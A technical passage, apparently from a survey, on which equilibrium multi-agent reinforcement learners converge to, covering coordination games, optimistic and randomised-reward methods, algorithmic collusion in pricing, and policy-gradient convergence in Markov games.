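Here $\epsilon$ is the margin of the stag equilibrium divided by that of the hare equilibrium, which is $d/b$ in the example game. The limit is 27% for $c = -5$ and 2% for $c = -100$, and it includes every starting point at which at least one agent is above the threshold. For small steps, the averaging rule gives the exact chance, which is $2\epsilon^2/(1+\epsilon)^2$ when $\epsilon$ is at most 1. This is 4% for $c = -5$ and 0.02% for $c = -100$.

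Tang and colleagues also ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, ten times on each of the four games. It rarely reached the stag equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, plot learning paths from four starting points in another stag hunt. Three paths lead to the worse equilibrium, and the fourth, which starts near the better one, reaches it. Their remedy, covered in a later section, is to remove the worse equilibrium with small payments during learning.

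### The climbing and penalty games

Two games from Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, have been standard tests ever since. Both are fully cooperative, so the agents always receive the same reward and never disagree about which outcome is best. The first is the climbing game:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
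| **Y** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Z** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Both (X, X) and (Y, Y) are strict equilibria. An agent that deviates alone from (X, X) loses at least 11, while the row agent loses only 1 by switching from Y to Z at (Y, Y). A designer who judged by these margins would expect the agents to learn (X, X).

Against a partner that chooses at random, however, the row agent earns an average of −6.3 from X, −7.7 from Y and 3.7 from Z. The column agent earns −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, two Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration therefore began by playing (Z, Z), which is not an equilibrium. The column agent then found that Y earned 6 against Z, and switched to Y. The row agent followed, since against Y it earns 7 from Y and only 6 from Z, and both agents stayed at (Y, Y).

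Action Z determines which equilibrium the agents reach, even though neither equilibrium includes it. In the two-action game without Z, (X, X) would be risk-dominant, because switching alone from X to Y at (X, X) lowers an agent's payoff by 41, while switching alone from Y to X at (Y, Y) lowers it by 37. A designer who compares only the target equilibrium with its rival can therefore predict the wrong outcome.

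The second game has a penalty $k$, which is zero or negative:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Y** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Z** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The game has two best equilibria, (X, X) and (Z, Z), and a safe one at (Y, Y). Against a random partner, X and Z each earn $(10+k)/3$ and Y earns 2/3, so Y earns the most when the penalty $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials at each of a range of penalties and found that the agents reached a best equilibrium less often as the penalty grew.

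Claus and Boutilier also compared agents that record only their own actions with agents that see their partner's actions and learn a value for every joint action. The second group learned that (X, X) gives a higher reward than (Y, Y) but did little better, because they still chose actions by expected reward given their partner's past play, which favours Y if the partner has usually played Y. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of agent reach a pure equilibrium with probability approaching 1 if exploration and learning rates decline suitably, but the theorem doesn't specify which equilibrium they reach.

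In *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, Fulda and Ventura distinguish two problems that these games combine. The first is action shadowing, where an agent's average reward for an action can hide a good joint outcome because it also includes bad ones. The second is that agents may have to choose between several equally good equilibria, such as (X, X) and (Z, Z) in the penalty game. Fulda and Ventura prove that cooperative Q-learners behave optimally if neither problem is present and each agent learns a best response to the others.

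#### Deep learners on the same games

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) tested nine deep learning algorithms on both games. Some trained each agent separately, and others used information about all the agents during training. Each episode lasted 25 rounds, so the best possible total was 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game. The researchers trained each algorithm five times, for 250,000 or 2.5 million rounds depending on its type.

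In the penalty game with $k = 0$, all nine algorithms earned 250 or very close to it. With $k = -25$ or lower, all nine earned about 50, which is what (Y, Y) yields over 25 rounds. This matches the comparison with a random partner, which predicts a switch to (Y, Y) when $k$ falls below $-8$.

In the climbing game, average totals ranged from 170 to 195. Four of the policy-gradient methods earned exactly 175 in every run, or 7 per round. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, but its runs differed widely. The reported average and spread fit two runs at 11 per round, one at 7 and two at 5, so some agents found the best equilibrium while others had not left (Z, Z). Methods with a central critic did no better than their independent versions. Researchers still test new algorithms on the climbing game, for example in *QSIM* (2026).

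### Optimistic learners

Averaging can hide the good action. Fulda and Ventura describe a method by Lauer and Riedmiller that avoids this by having each agent store the highest reward it has received from each action instead of the average. In the climbing game, the row agent's values become 11, 7 and 6, and both agents choose X. In the example game with $b = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$, the stored value of A is 1 and that of B is 0.9, so the threshold disappears and the starting point no longer matters. The agents don't need to see each other's actions.

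This works only if rewards are deterministic. If B earned 2 by luck in one round out of a hundred, an optimistic agent would value it at 2 from then on. Fulda and Ventura report that a variant for noisy rewards, which combines the ordinary average with a bonus, succeeds in some noisy versions of the climbing game but not in every noisy environment.

Optimism alone also doesn't help agents choose between equally good equilibria. In the penalty game, X and Z are both worth 10 to an optimistic agent, and if the agents choose differently they receive the penalty. Claus and Boutilier tried three forms of optimism with $k = -10$. Agents that explored according to the best possible reward of each action did badly. Agents that multiplied this reward by the estimated chance that their partner would play the matching action reached a best equilibrium every time. So did agents that gave equal weight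 to the best possible and the expected reward, and these earned more while learning. The two successful versions require agents to see each other's actions.

Optimistic updates can also help in deep learning. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic update earned the full 275 in the climbing game and 250 in the penalty game at every penalty down to −100. Three other methods in the same comparison earned 150 to 175 in the climbing game, and 50 in the penalty game once the penalty reached −25.

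### Pareto Actor-Critic

Christianos and colleagues build the optimistic assumption into an actor-critic method for no-conflict games, in which all the agents have the same favourite outcomes even if their rewards for other outcomes differ. During training, a critic estimates the value of every joint action. When an agent updates its policy, it evaluates each of its own actions as if the others would respond with whatever is best for it. Since the others have the same favourite outcome, this assumption is correct once all the agents have learned.

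In the Pareto Actor-Critic paper's stag hunt, a player earns 4 if both hunt the stag, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for taking a hare alone, and 2 if both take hares. If the partner chooses each action with equal probability, the stag earns 2 on average and the hare 2.5, so ordinary policy gradient moves towards the hare, which makes the stag less attractive to the partner. Pareto Actor-Critic instead compares the highest payoff each action can earn, 4 for the stag and 3 for the hare, so it moves towards the stag whatever the partner currently does.

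In experiments with five runs per game, it was the only method to reach a best equilibrium in all three matrix games: the climbing game with two agents, a three-agent version, and the penalty game with $k = -100$. A Q-learning method with the same optimistic assumption solved both climbing games, but its agents sometimes picked mismatched actions in the penalty game. The standard policy-gradient methods MAA2C and MAPPO reached a best equilibrium in the penalty game, although both had settled at (Y, Y) in the 2020 benchmark. Each agent had its own network in the later study, while the benchmark results above come from agents that shared one, so details of the training set-up can change which equilibrium deep learners find.

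Persisting with a risky joint action can reduce returns during training. In a grid game where two agents must push a boulder together and lose reward for pushing alone, Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training before it overtook the other methods.

The method also needs much more computation as the number of agents grows. With ten agents and four actions each, every agent has to consider 262,144 combinations of the others' actions. Christianos and colleagues approximate the method by adding up values for pairs of agents, but agents using this approximation settled at a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game, where the best reward depends on all three agents at once.

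For a reward designer, the main limitation is the no-conflict assumption, because optimistic methods lead agents to the outcome that gives them the highest reward, even if the designer intended a different one. If $b$ were 1.2 in the example game, (A, A) would still be a strict equilibrium, but these methods would lead the agents away from it.

### Log-linear learning and rare mistakes

The methods above change what agents believe about their partners. Another approach is to let agents keep making occasional mistakes indefinitely and find the outcomes where they spend most of their time. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend in it does not go to zero as mistakes become rarer.

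In log-linear learning, the classic example, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action each round while the others repeat theirs. It picks each action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_a/\tau}$, where $r_a$ is what $a$ would earn against the others' current actions and $\tau$ is the temperature. In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent at each joint action is proportional to $e^{\Phi/\tau}$, where $\Phi$ is the potential of that joint action. When $\tau$ is low, the agents therefore eventually spend nearly all their time at the joint actions with the highest potential, wherever they started.

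Log-linear learning selects the equilibrium with the highest potential. In the example game the potential is $d$ at the target (A, A) and $b$ at (B, B), so this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. With $b = 0.4$, $d = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the agents spend about 400 times as long at (B, B) as at the target. If $d$ is raised to 0.5, they spend about 7 times as long at the target as at (B, B), and if $\tau$ is also lowered to 0.02, about 150 times as long. In the climbing game the potential is the shared reward, so the same rule selects (X, X).

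This may take a very long time. To leave (B, B), one agent has to choose A even though B gives a reward 0.4 higher. At $\tau = 0.05$ this happens about once in 3,000 revisions, and at $\tau = 0.02$ about once in 500 million. A low temperature makes the selection sharper but can delay it beyond any realistic training run. The method also assumes that agents take turns to revise and know what reward each of their actions would bring.

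Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, cite two other rules of this type. One selects pure equilibria with the highest total reward, and the other can select the joint actions with the highest total reward even if these are not an equilibrium.

### Training on randomised rewards

Tang and colleagues leave the learning algorithm alone and change the rewards it trains on. Their method has four steps:

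1. Draw several random versions of the reward function.
2. Train a set of agents on each version.
3. Score all the resulting policies with the original rewards and keep the best.
4. Continue training these on the original rewards.

Random rewards only help get some of the agents into the basin of attraction of the better equilibrium. If that equilibrium is strict, further training will probably keep them there.

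In the stag hunt, suppose each of the four rewards is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In a quarter of the resulting games, hunting the stag is better whatever the partner does. In another quarter, both equilibria are strict, and by symmetry half of all starting points lead to the stag. Each attempt, which draws new rewards and trains on them, therefore succeeds with probability 3/8 regardless of the original penalty, and at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99%. (Tang and colleagues give $1 - 0.6^N$ as the minimum for $N$ attempts, which implies a slightly higher chance per attempt.) By contrast, restarting policy gradient on the original rewards takes more attempts as the penalty grows.

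They also tested the method in larger games, with three runs each. In Monster-Hunt, two agents on a 5-by-5 grid can eat apples worth 2 each or catch a monster. Catching it together earns each agent 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. Standard policy gradient and five other methods, including one in which the agents shared their rewards, learned strategies with lower payoffs. One useful random version of the rewards kept the 5 for a joint catch and set the other two to zero. With these rewards, the agents learned to wait together in one cell for the monster. After further training on the original rewards, the full method found the best strategy, in which the agents meet first and then go after the monster side by side.

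In a version of the online game Agar.io where agents can eat each other without a penalty for the loser, agents trained with the method earned 8.9, compared with 3.3 for ordinary agents trained in parallel and 3.2 for agents with an exploration bonus. The method's agents hunted together and took turns feeding part of themselves to each other.

The method requires a designer who can change the rewards during training and recognise a good result. It is practical only if the reward function has few components, because random changes to thousands of separate rewards would rarely help.

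### When agents learn to collude

In the games above, the designer wants the outcome that the agents like best. But in a market, a regulator or the owner of a trading platform usually wants sellers to compete, and the sellers earn more if they don't.

Calvano and co-authors published the best-known early experiments in 2020. Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and could react to the previous round's prices. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without being instructed to collude and without any way to communicate. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

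A small example shows how such behaviour can be an equilibrium. Two firms choose how many units to produce, at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This competitive outcome is a strict equilibrium of the one-shot game, because a firm that switches alone to 3 or 5 units earns 15. If both produce 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 18, but a firm that switches alone to 4 earns 20.

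Firms that remember past rounds can prevent this. Suppose both produce 3 units, but respond to any deviation by producing 4 each for two rounds. A firm that deviates earns 20 + 16 + 16 = 52 over three rounds, while one that complies earns 54. If the firms care enough about future profits, collusion is an equilibrium of the repeated game. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the question is again which one the agents learn.

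Wang and Wu answer this for one family of learners. Each agent holds beliefs about the others' policies, and learning proceeds in long epochs:

1. The agents play with fixed policies and observe each other's actions, possibly with noise.
2. Each agent may then test whether its beliefs fit what it observed.
3. If they don't fit, it draws new beliefs at random. If they do, it normally keeps them, but with probability $\xi^{f(V)}$ it draws new ones anyway. $V$ is the discounted reward it expects, $f$ is an increasing function chosen by whoever designs the learner, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1.
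4. It adopts a softmax best response to its beliefs.

Agents that expect high rewards therefore explore less. Wang and Wu prove that as $\xi$ approaches zero, the agents spend almost all their time at approximate equilibria that maximize the lowest $f(V)$ among the agents. The agent with the lowest value explores most and is most likely to disturb an equilibrium, so an equilibrium lasts longer when its lowest value is higher.

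Under this rule, with $f(V) = V$ and $\xi = 0.01$, a satisfied agent in the example game explores with probability 1% at (A, A), but about 16% at (B, B) if $b = 0.4$. The rule therefore still selects the target (A, A) even with $d = 0.1$, whereas log-linear learning selects (B, B) in the same game. Whether an equilibrium is stochastically stable thus depends on the learning rule as well as the equilibrium, since log-linear learning selects according to the payoff an agent loses by making a mistake, while this rule selects according to the payoffs agents receive before they explore.

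The same rule that helps a cooperative designer works against a market regulator. Wang and Wu consider firms that repeatedly choose quantities, as in the example above, and assume that some combination of outputs gives every firm a higher profit than the competitive equilibrium does. If the firms remember enough rounds, care enough about the future and observe each other accurately enough, there are learning parameters for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. The lowest-earning firm then earns more than the lowest-earning firm does in the competitive equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often the monopoly level. A longer memory never reduces the lowest expected profit among the firms in the selected outcomes.

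The competitive outcome is strict in the one-shot game, but that does not ensure that the firms settle on it here. However, the theorem describes only the limit as exploration becomes arbitrarily rare, and it does not establish how long the firms take to get there. Wang and Wu also note that the number of states grows quickly with the length of memory, and that their method requires firms to know the model of the market and to coordinate their epochs and restarts. Pricing software that learns only from its own profits does not meet these requirements.

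#### Equilibria or failures to learn

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the earlier pricing experiments. Calvano and co-authors took the temporary price cuts after a deviation as evidence that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as in a collusive equilibrium. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that apparent collusion can instead come from too little exploration. On this view, the programs keep prices high because they stopped experimenting before learning that undercutting is profitable.

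The production example shows how the two explanations differ. If the firms have no memory, they cannot punish each other, and producing 3 units each is not an equilibrium because either firm could earn 2 more by switching to 4. Learners that stay there have failed to learn. If the firms have memory and would respond to a deviation with two rounds of punishment, the same outputs can be an equilibrium. A researcher can check which explanation applies by fixing the final policies of all agents but one and computing the remaining agent's best response. If that agent would gain by deviating, the outcome was not an equilibrium, even if the others cut their prices for a while after a deviation. By this standard, the Q-learners' low bids in the first-price auctions described earlier were a failure to learn, since a slightly higher bid would have been profitable.

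Wang and Wu's theorem shows that learning can select collusion as a genuine equilibrium, but it doesn't establish what happened in the earlier experiments. The theorem assumes learners that keep testing their beliefs, which rules out stable outcomes far from equilibrium, whereas Q-learning has no such test.

How a regulator should respond depends on why prices are high. Longer training or more experimentation should lower prices that are high because the agents explored too little. If the high prices are an equilibrium, better learners will find them more reliably, and the regulator has to change the rewards or limit what the agents can observe and remember.

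## Convergence in Markov games

When one agent deviates from a strict target equilibrium in a matrix game, it loses reward in that round and nothing else changes. In a Markov game, the deviation can also change the next state, and so the agent's later rewards. A designer who compares only immediate rewards may therefore think a target is strict even though an agent could deviate without losing reward in the long run.

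### Margins in long-run reward

The example game can be extended to a Markov game with two states. In the "normal" state, the agents play the example game with $d = 0.1$, and they stay there as long as both play A. If either plays B, they spend the next step in a "recovery" state, where each agent earns $w$ for playing A and $w - 0.5$ for playing B, whatever its partner does. Play then returns to normal. The target is for both agents to play A in both states, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.8.

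In the normal state, agents that follow the target earn 1 per step forever, a discounted return of $1/(1-0.8) = 5$. An agent that plays B once earns 0.9 immediately, then $w$ in the recovery state, then 1 per step again. Its discounted return is $0.9 + 0.8w + 0.64 \times 5$, which is $0.9 - 0.8w$ less than 5.

| Recovery reward $w$ | Immediate loss from playing B | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
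| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.125 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.06 |

A designer might raise the reward for recovery slightly so that the agents learn to do repairs well. At 1.125 the margin disappears, and at 1.2 the agents gain by breaking things on purpose. Future rewards can also create a margin. With $d = 0$ and $w = 0.5$, playing B doesn't reduce the immediate reward but lowers the long-run reward by 0.4.

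The discount factor $\gamma$, which designers often treat as a training setting, can also determine whether the target is an equilibrium. With $d = 0.1$ and $w = 1.2$, the long-run loss is $0.1 - 0.2\gamma$, which is positive only if $\gamma$ is below 0.5.

In general, suppose all the other agents follow the target. If agent $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to the target, its long-run reward is

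$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s'),$$

where $V_i(s')$ is what it earns from state $s'$ onwards under the target. A strict Markov perfect equilibrium is a joint policy that prescribes one action per agent in every state, such that $Q_i(s,a) < V_i(s)$ for every agent, every state and every other action. The margin is the smallest of the differences $V_i(s) - Q_i(s,a)$. It is enough to check single deviations, because if none of them pays, no longer plan of deviations pays either.

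A policy can be strict in one state and weak in another. With $w = 1.125$, an agent loses 0.5 by playing B in the recovery state but nothing by playing it in the normal state. Such ties are common when rewards depend only on success. In Commons Harvest, a game used in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent succeeds if it collects an apple and nobody ever zaps it. Once another agent has zapped it, it can no longer succeed. All its remaining actions, including zapping the others, are then worth the same to it, so no policy in that game is strict in every state.

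### Policy gradient near a target

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, extend the local theory of matrix games to Markov games. In their model, each episode ends with at least some probability $\zeta$ after every step. A constant 20% chance of ending has the same effect on expected reward as a discount factor of 0.8. The agents keep their policies fixed during an episode and then all take a gradient step:

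$$\pi_{n+1} = \text{proj}(\pi_n + \eta_n \hat v_n)$$

Here $\pi_n$ lists every agent's action probabilities in every state, $\eta_n$ is the step size, and $\hat v_n$ estimates the gradient $v(\pi_n)$ of each agent's expected reward with respect to its own probabilities. The projection moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities.

As in matrix games, the proof depends on the drift $\langle v(\pi), \pi - \pi^*\rangle$, which is negative when the gradients on balance point towards the target $\pi^*$. Giannou and colleagues classify Nash policies by how strongly the gradients pull towards them. A policy of any type in the table also belongs to every type below it.

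| Type of Nash policy | Drift close to $\pi^*$ | Result for policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | at most $-\mu\lVert\pi-\pi^*\rVert$ | exact convergence in finitely many steps, with a modified projection |
| Second-order stationary | at most $-\mu\lVert\pi-\pi^*\rVert^2$ | convergence at a known rate |
| Stable | negative | convergence, but no rate |
| Nash | no condition | none |

The constant $\mu$ is positive. At a distance of 0.01 from the target, the guaranteed pull is $0.01\mu$ for a strict policy but only $0.0001\mu$ for one that is merely second-order stationary. (The paper defines second-order stationarity by a condition on second derivatives. The strict target in the example game fails that condition when $b + d$ is positive, but it satisfies the inequality in the table, from which the convergence theorem starts.)

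It is unclear how much the middle rows add. In matrix games without coincidental ties, only strict equilibria attract FTRL learners. Giannou and colleagues say that it is not trivial to construct a non-strict equilibrium in a Markov game that satisfies the second-order inequality. So for now, a designer who wants these guarantees should aim for a strict equilibrium.

#### Learning from sampled episodes

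The agents don't need to know the game. With REINFORCE, each agent estimates its gradient from its own rewards:

1. It plays an episode with its current policy, except that it chooses uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon_n$ at each step.
2. It adds up its rewards to get a total $R$.
3. Each time it took action $a$ in state $s$, it adds $R$ divided by the probability of that action to the estimate for the pair $(s,a)$.
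4. It takes a gradient step and projects.

The estimates can be very noisy. If an agent takes an action that had a probability of 5% and the episode's total is 4, the agent adds 4/0.05 = 80 to the estimate for that action. As in matrix games, exploration limits this noise but biases the estimates. The paper's bound on their variance is proportional to $1/(\varepsilon_n\zeta^4)$, so halving $\zeta$ makes the bound 16 times larger and roughly doubles the length of episodes.

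Suppose step sizes fall like $1/n^p$ and exploration like $1/n^r$. The conditions for convergence are $p > 2/3$ and $1-p < r < 2p-1$, the same as for FTRL agents that see only their own rewards in a matrix game. If the agents start close enough to a stable target and take small enough steps, they converge to it with probability as close to 1 as desired. This result is about the policies the agents actually play, not their average.

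For second-order stationary targets, REINFORCE can achieve an expected squared distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes, given that play stays near the target. This rate requires the step size to shrink like $1/n$ and the exploration rate like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The distance then falls like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. If the gradient estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance, the squared distance can fall like $1/n$, and halving the distance takes four times as many episodes.

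These rates also require large enough steps. If $\eta_n = \eta/n$ and $\mu\eta$ is below 1/4, the bound for REINFORCE weakens to $n^{-2\mu\eta}$. With $\mu\eta = 0.1$, for example, halving the squared distance takes 32 times as many episodes. But the early steps must be small enough to keep the agents near the target. The theorem meets both requirements with steps of the form $\eta/(n+m)$, where a large $m$ makes the early steps small without reducing the later ones much.

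### Reaching a strict target exactly

Ordinary policy gradient can repeatedly reach a strict target and then move away from it. Suppose an agent already plays A with certainty, and an unlucky gradient estimate, after scaling by the step size, favours B by 0.1. The projection then gives B a probability of 5%, and the agent has to unlearn B.

Lazy projection avoids this problem. The agent keeps a running total $y$ of all its gradient steps without projecting it, and obtains its policy by projecting a copy:

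$$y_{n+1} = y_n + \eta_n \hat v_n, \qquad \pi_{n+1} = \text{proj}(y_{n+1})$$

With two actions, the agent plays A with certainty whenever A's total exceeds B's by at least 1. If A leads by 5, an unlucky estimate that reduces the lead to 4.9 doesn't change the policy. This rule is the FTRL update with a quadratic penalty, applied separately in every state.

Giannou and colleagues prove that if agents using this method start with totals that favour a strict target strongly enough, then with high probability their learned policies equal the target exactly after some episode $n_0$. Earlier work had shown this only for agents that know their exact gradients. Agents using REINFORCE still explore during training, so their behaviour matches the target exactly only once exploration stops.

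The number of episodes needed is of order

$$n_0 = O\!\left(\left(\frac{M S A}{c\,\eta}\right)^{1/(1-p)}\right),$$

where $M$ measures the initial distance from the target, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, $c$ is the margin and step sizes are $\eta/n^p$. In each episode, the target action's lead grows on average by at least about $c$ times the step size. The first $n$ step sizes add up to roughly $\eta n^{1-p}$, so the lead is about $c\,\eta\, n^{1-p}$. Setting this equal to the lead that the agents need and solving for $n$ gives the bound.

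The exponent makes the bound very sensitive to the margin. With $p = 0.7$, a margin ten times smaller makes the bound about 2,150 times larger. With $p = 0.9$, it makes the bound ten billion times larger. At $p = 1$, the sum of the steps grows only like $\log n$, and the time needed grows exponentially in $1/c$. These are upper bounds, so actual learning may be much faster, but they suggest that shrinking the steps too quickly is unwise when the margin is small.

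#### Rarely visited states

The margin that drives learning also depends on how often the agents visit each state, because the gradient weights a state by its expected number of visits per episode. In the two-state example with $w = 0.5$, playing B once loses 0.5 in either state. Suppose each step ends the episode with probability 0.2 and 10% of episodes start in the recovery state. At the target, the agents visit the normal state 4.9 times per episode on average and the recovery state 0.1 times. The weighted margin for A over B is therefore 2.45 in the normal state but only 0.05 in the recovery state, so the agents learn how to act in the recovery state much more slowly.

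If no episodes started in recovery, agents at the target would never visit it and would have no reason to prefer either action there. The theory excludes this by assuming that every policy has a positive chance of visiting every state. A designer can meet this condition by starting some training episodes in each state.

#### Other assumptions

The theorems cover tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. All agents must observe the current state, and their policies can depend only on that state. This restriction excludes the punishment strategies that firms with memory can learn, unless the state records past actions. The starting point must also be close to the target, but the theorems don't specify how close.

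Giannou and colleagues use "deterministic" and "strict" interchangeably because the two coincide in almost all games. Designed rewards can be exceptions, so a designer should check strictness directly. In the two-state example with $w = 1.125$, always playing A is a deterministic Nash policy, but it is weak, so the finite-time result doesn't apply to it.

### Global guarantees and potential games

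In matrix games, the average play of no-regret learners is guaranteed to approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Such guarantees are harder to obtain in Markov games, and Giannou and colleagues cite strong lower bounds on the difficulty of computing even these equilibria. They also describe an algorithm, V-learning, whose long-run frequency of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but as with matrix games, we can infer little from this about the policies the agents end up with.

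Stronger results exist for Markov potential games, which extend potential games to several states. When one agent alone changes its policy, a potential function $\Phi$ changes by the same amount as that agent's long-run reward. The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same reward. When each agent follows the gradient of its own long-run reward, the agents together perform gradient ascent on $\Phi$.

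According to Giannou and colleagues, existing results for policy gradient in these games hold from any starting point but guarantee only that at least one joint policy visited during training, the best iterate, is close to a Nash policy. In one such result, the error falls like $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many episodes. Giannou and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of result by training first with a constant step size and then with one that falls like $1/n$, so that the agents settle near whatever joint policy they have found.

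These results don't ensure that the learners reach the designer's target. The example game with $d = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ is a single-state Markov potential game, and policy gradient with small steps approaches a Nash policy from almost every starting point. But from 92% of starting points, that policy is (B, B). Global theorems guarantee convergence to some equilibrium from any start, without specifying which one. Local theorems guarantee convergence to a specific equilibrium if the learners start near it.

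There is an exception if the target is also the best outcome for everyone. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to reach team-optimal policies in teams and common-interest games. Each agent sees only the state, its own actions and its own costs. A fast process uses a variant of Q-learning to evaluate the current policies, while a slower one searches over policies. The guarantee doesn't help a designer who wants the agents to settle on an equilibrium other than the team optimum.

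The evidence that ordinary independent Q-learning converges is weaker. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) reports that convergence to Nash equilibrium without any information about the other agents has been shown only for two-player zero-sum games and two-player partnership games, in which both players have the same interests. It reports no known convergence result of this kind for more than two players. Other Q-learning schemes obtain stronger convergence results by giving agents information about one another or by synchronising the phases in which they explore.

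#### Predicting where learning leads

Outside these classes, a designer can try to predict the outcome for a particular game. Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, derives a differential equation that approximates the learning dynamics, much as the replicator equation does for exponential weights in matrix games. Kerzreho divides the learning rate by a large number $N$ and makes $N$ times as many updates. The game then passes through its states many times before the policies change noticeably, so one can replace each random update with its average over the states and actions that the current policies produce.

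Kerzreho proves that learning approaches the solution of this equation over any fixed period as $N$ grows, with an error of order at most $N^{-1/5}$. Halving this bound requires a learning rate 32 times smaller. The agents' action probabilities must change continuously with their estimates, which allows Boltzmann exploration but not ε-greedy choice. The result doesn't assume that learning converges, so the equation can also show cycles. A designer who knows the game can solve the equation from several starting points and see which lead to the target.

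### Nash-Q and the grid games

An older approach builds equilibrium into the learning rule. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003), each agent estimates the value of every joint action for every agent. When the game moves to a new state, the agent treats its estimates for that state as a matrix game and computes a Nash equilibrium. It then uses the equilibrium value where ordinary Q-learning would use the value of its own best action. Agents must therefore observe each other's actions and rewards. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) describes methods with such requirements as closer to algorithms for computing an equilibrium than to the way self-interested agents would naturally learn.

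The convergence theorem for Nash-Q has restrictive conditions. As Rawat explains, one version requires every matrix game that arises during learning to have a joint action that is best for all agents. Another requires every such game to have a saddle point, a kind of equilibrium whose value is unique. If a game has several equilibria with different values, agents may base their updates on different ones and never agree.

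Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q in two games in which two agents move to goals on a small grid. The agents have different goals in one game and share a goal in the other. Both games violated the theorem's conditions during learning. Rawat reports that Nash-Q still converged in all trials of the game with separate goals, compared with 20% for independent Q-learning. In the shared-goal game, Nash-Q converged in only 68–90% of trials.

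The game with separate goals has several equilibria because the agents can take different routes, but all of them have the same values. The shared-goal game has three sets of equilibrium values. A theorem in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* helps explain the difference. The paper proves that, in games of limited length, tabular Nash-Q converges if small estimation errors cause only small changes in the value of the equilibrium the agents select. This condition holds automatically if all equilibria have the same value, but otherwise a tiny error can make the agents switch to an equilibrium with quite different values.

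Better algorithms can remove some of the failures. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) reran both grid games with a variant called Delayed Nash Q-learning, which reached a Nash equilibrium every time. But any Nash equilibrium counted as a success, including ones a designer might not want.

#### When the pure equilibrium is weak

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games* (2014) includes a useful test with a single state and the following rewards:

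| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (Z, Z), where both agents earn 1. It is weak, because either agent could switch to X or Y and still earn 1. In the mixed equilibrium, both agents play X and Y half the time each and earn 1/2 on average. Over 100 runs, Nash-Q cycled or settled on something other than an equilibrium 95 times, and reached (Z, Z) three times. The paper's own actor-critic method always reached an equilibrium, but it was the mixed one in 99 runs. Both methods would therefore have failed a designer who wanted (Z, Z) in almost every run.

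In a contrasting case from Rawat, two firms choose whole quantities from 0 to 9, each unit costs 1 to produce, and the price is 10 minus total output. Of the three pure equilibria, (3, 3), (2, 4) and (4, 2), only (3, 3) is strict. At (2, 4), for example, either firm alone could switch to 3 units and earn the same profit. Across 20 runs, firms using independent Q-learning produced 2.95 units on average, and those using Nash-Q produced 2.89. These results fit the idea that strict equilibria attract learners, although some runs could have ended elsewhere and still produced these averages. Independent Q-learning also did about as well here as Nash-Q, which needs far more information.

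### Deep learners

None of the policy gradient theorems above covers neural networks. Updating a tabular policy in one state leaves it unchanged in the others, but a network uses the same parameters for many states. If the target action is A in a common state and B in a similar but rare one, frequent updates towards A can make A more likely in the rare state too. A positive margin in every state therefore doesn't ensure that the network's policy moves towards the target in every state.

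The evidence is therefore mostly experimental. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* compares IPPO, independent Q-learning (IQL), versions of both that model how other agents respond (PR2), and tabular Nash-Q. Each agent has a goal for the whole episode, such as reaching a cell without a collision, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained every method five times on each of eight games.

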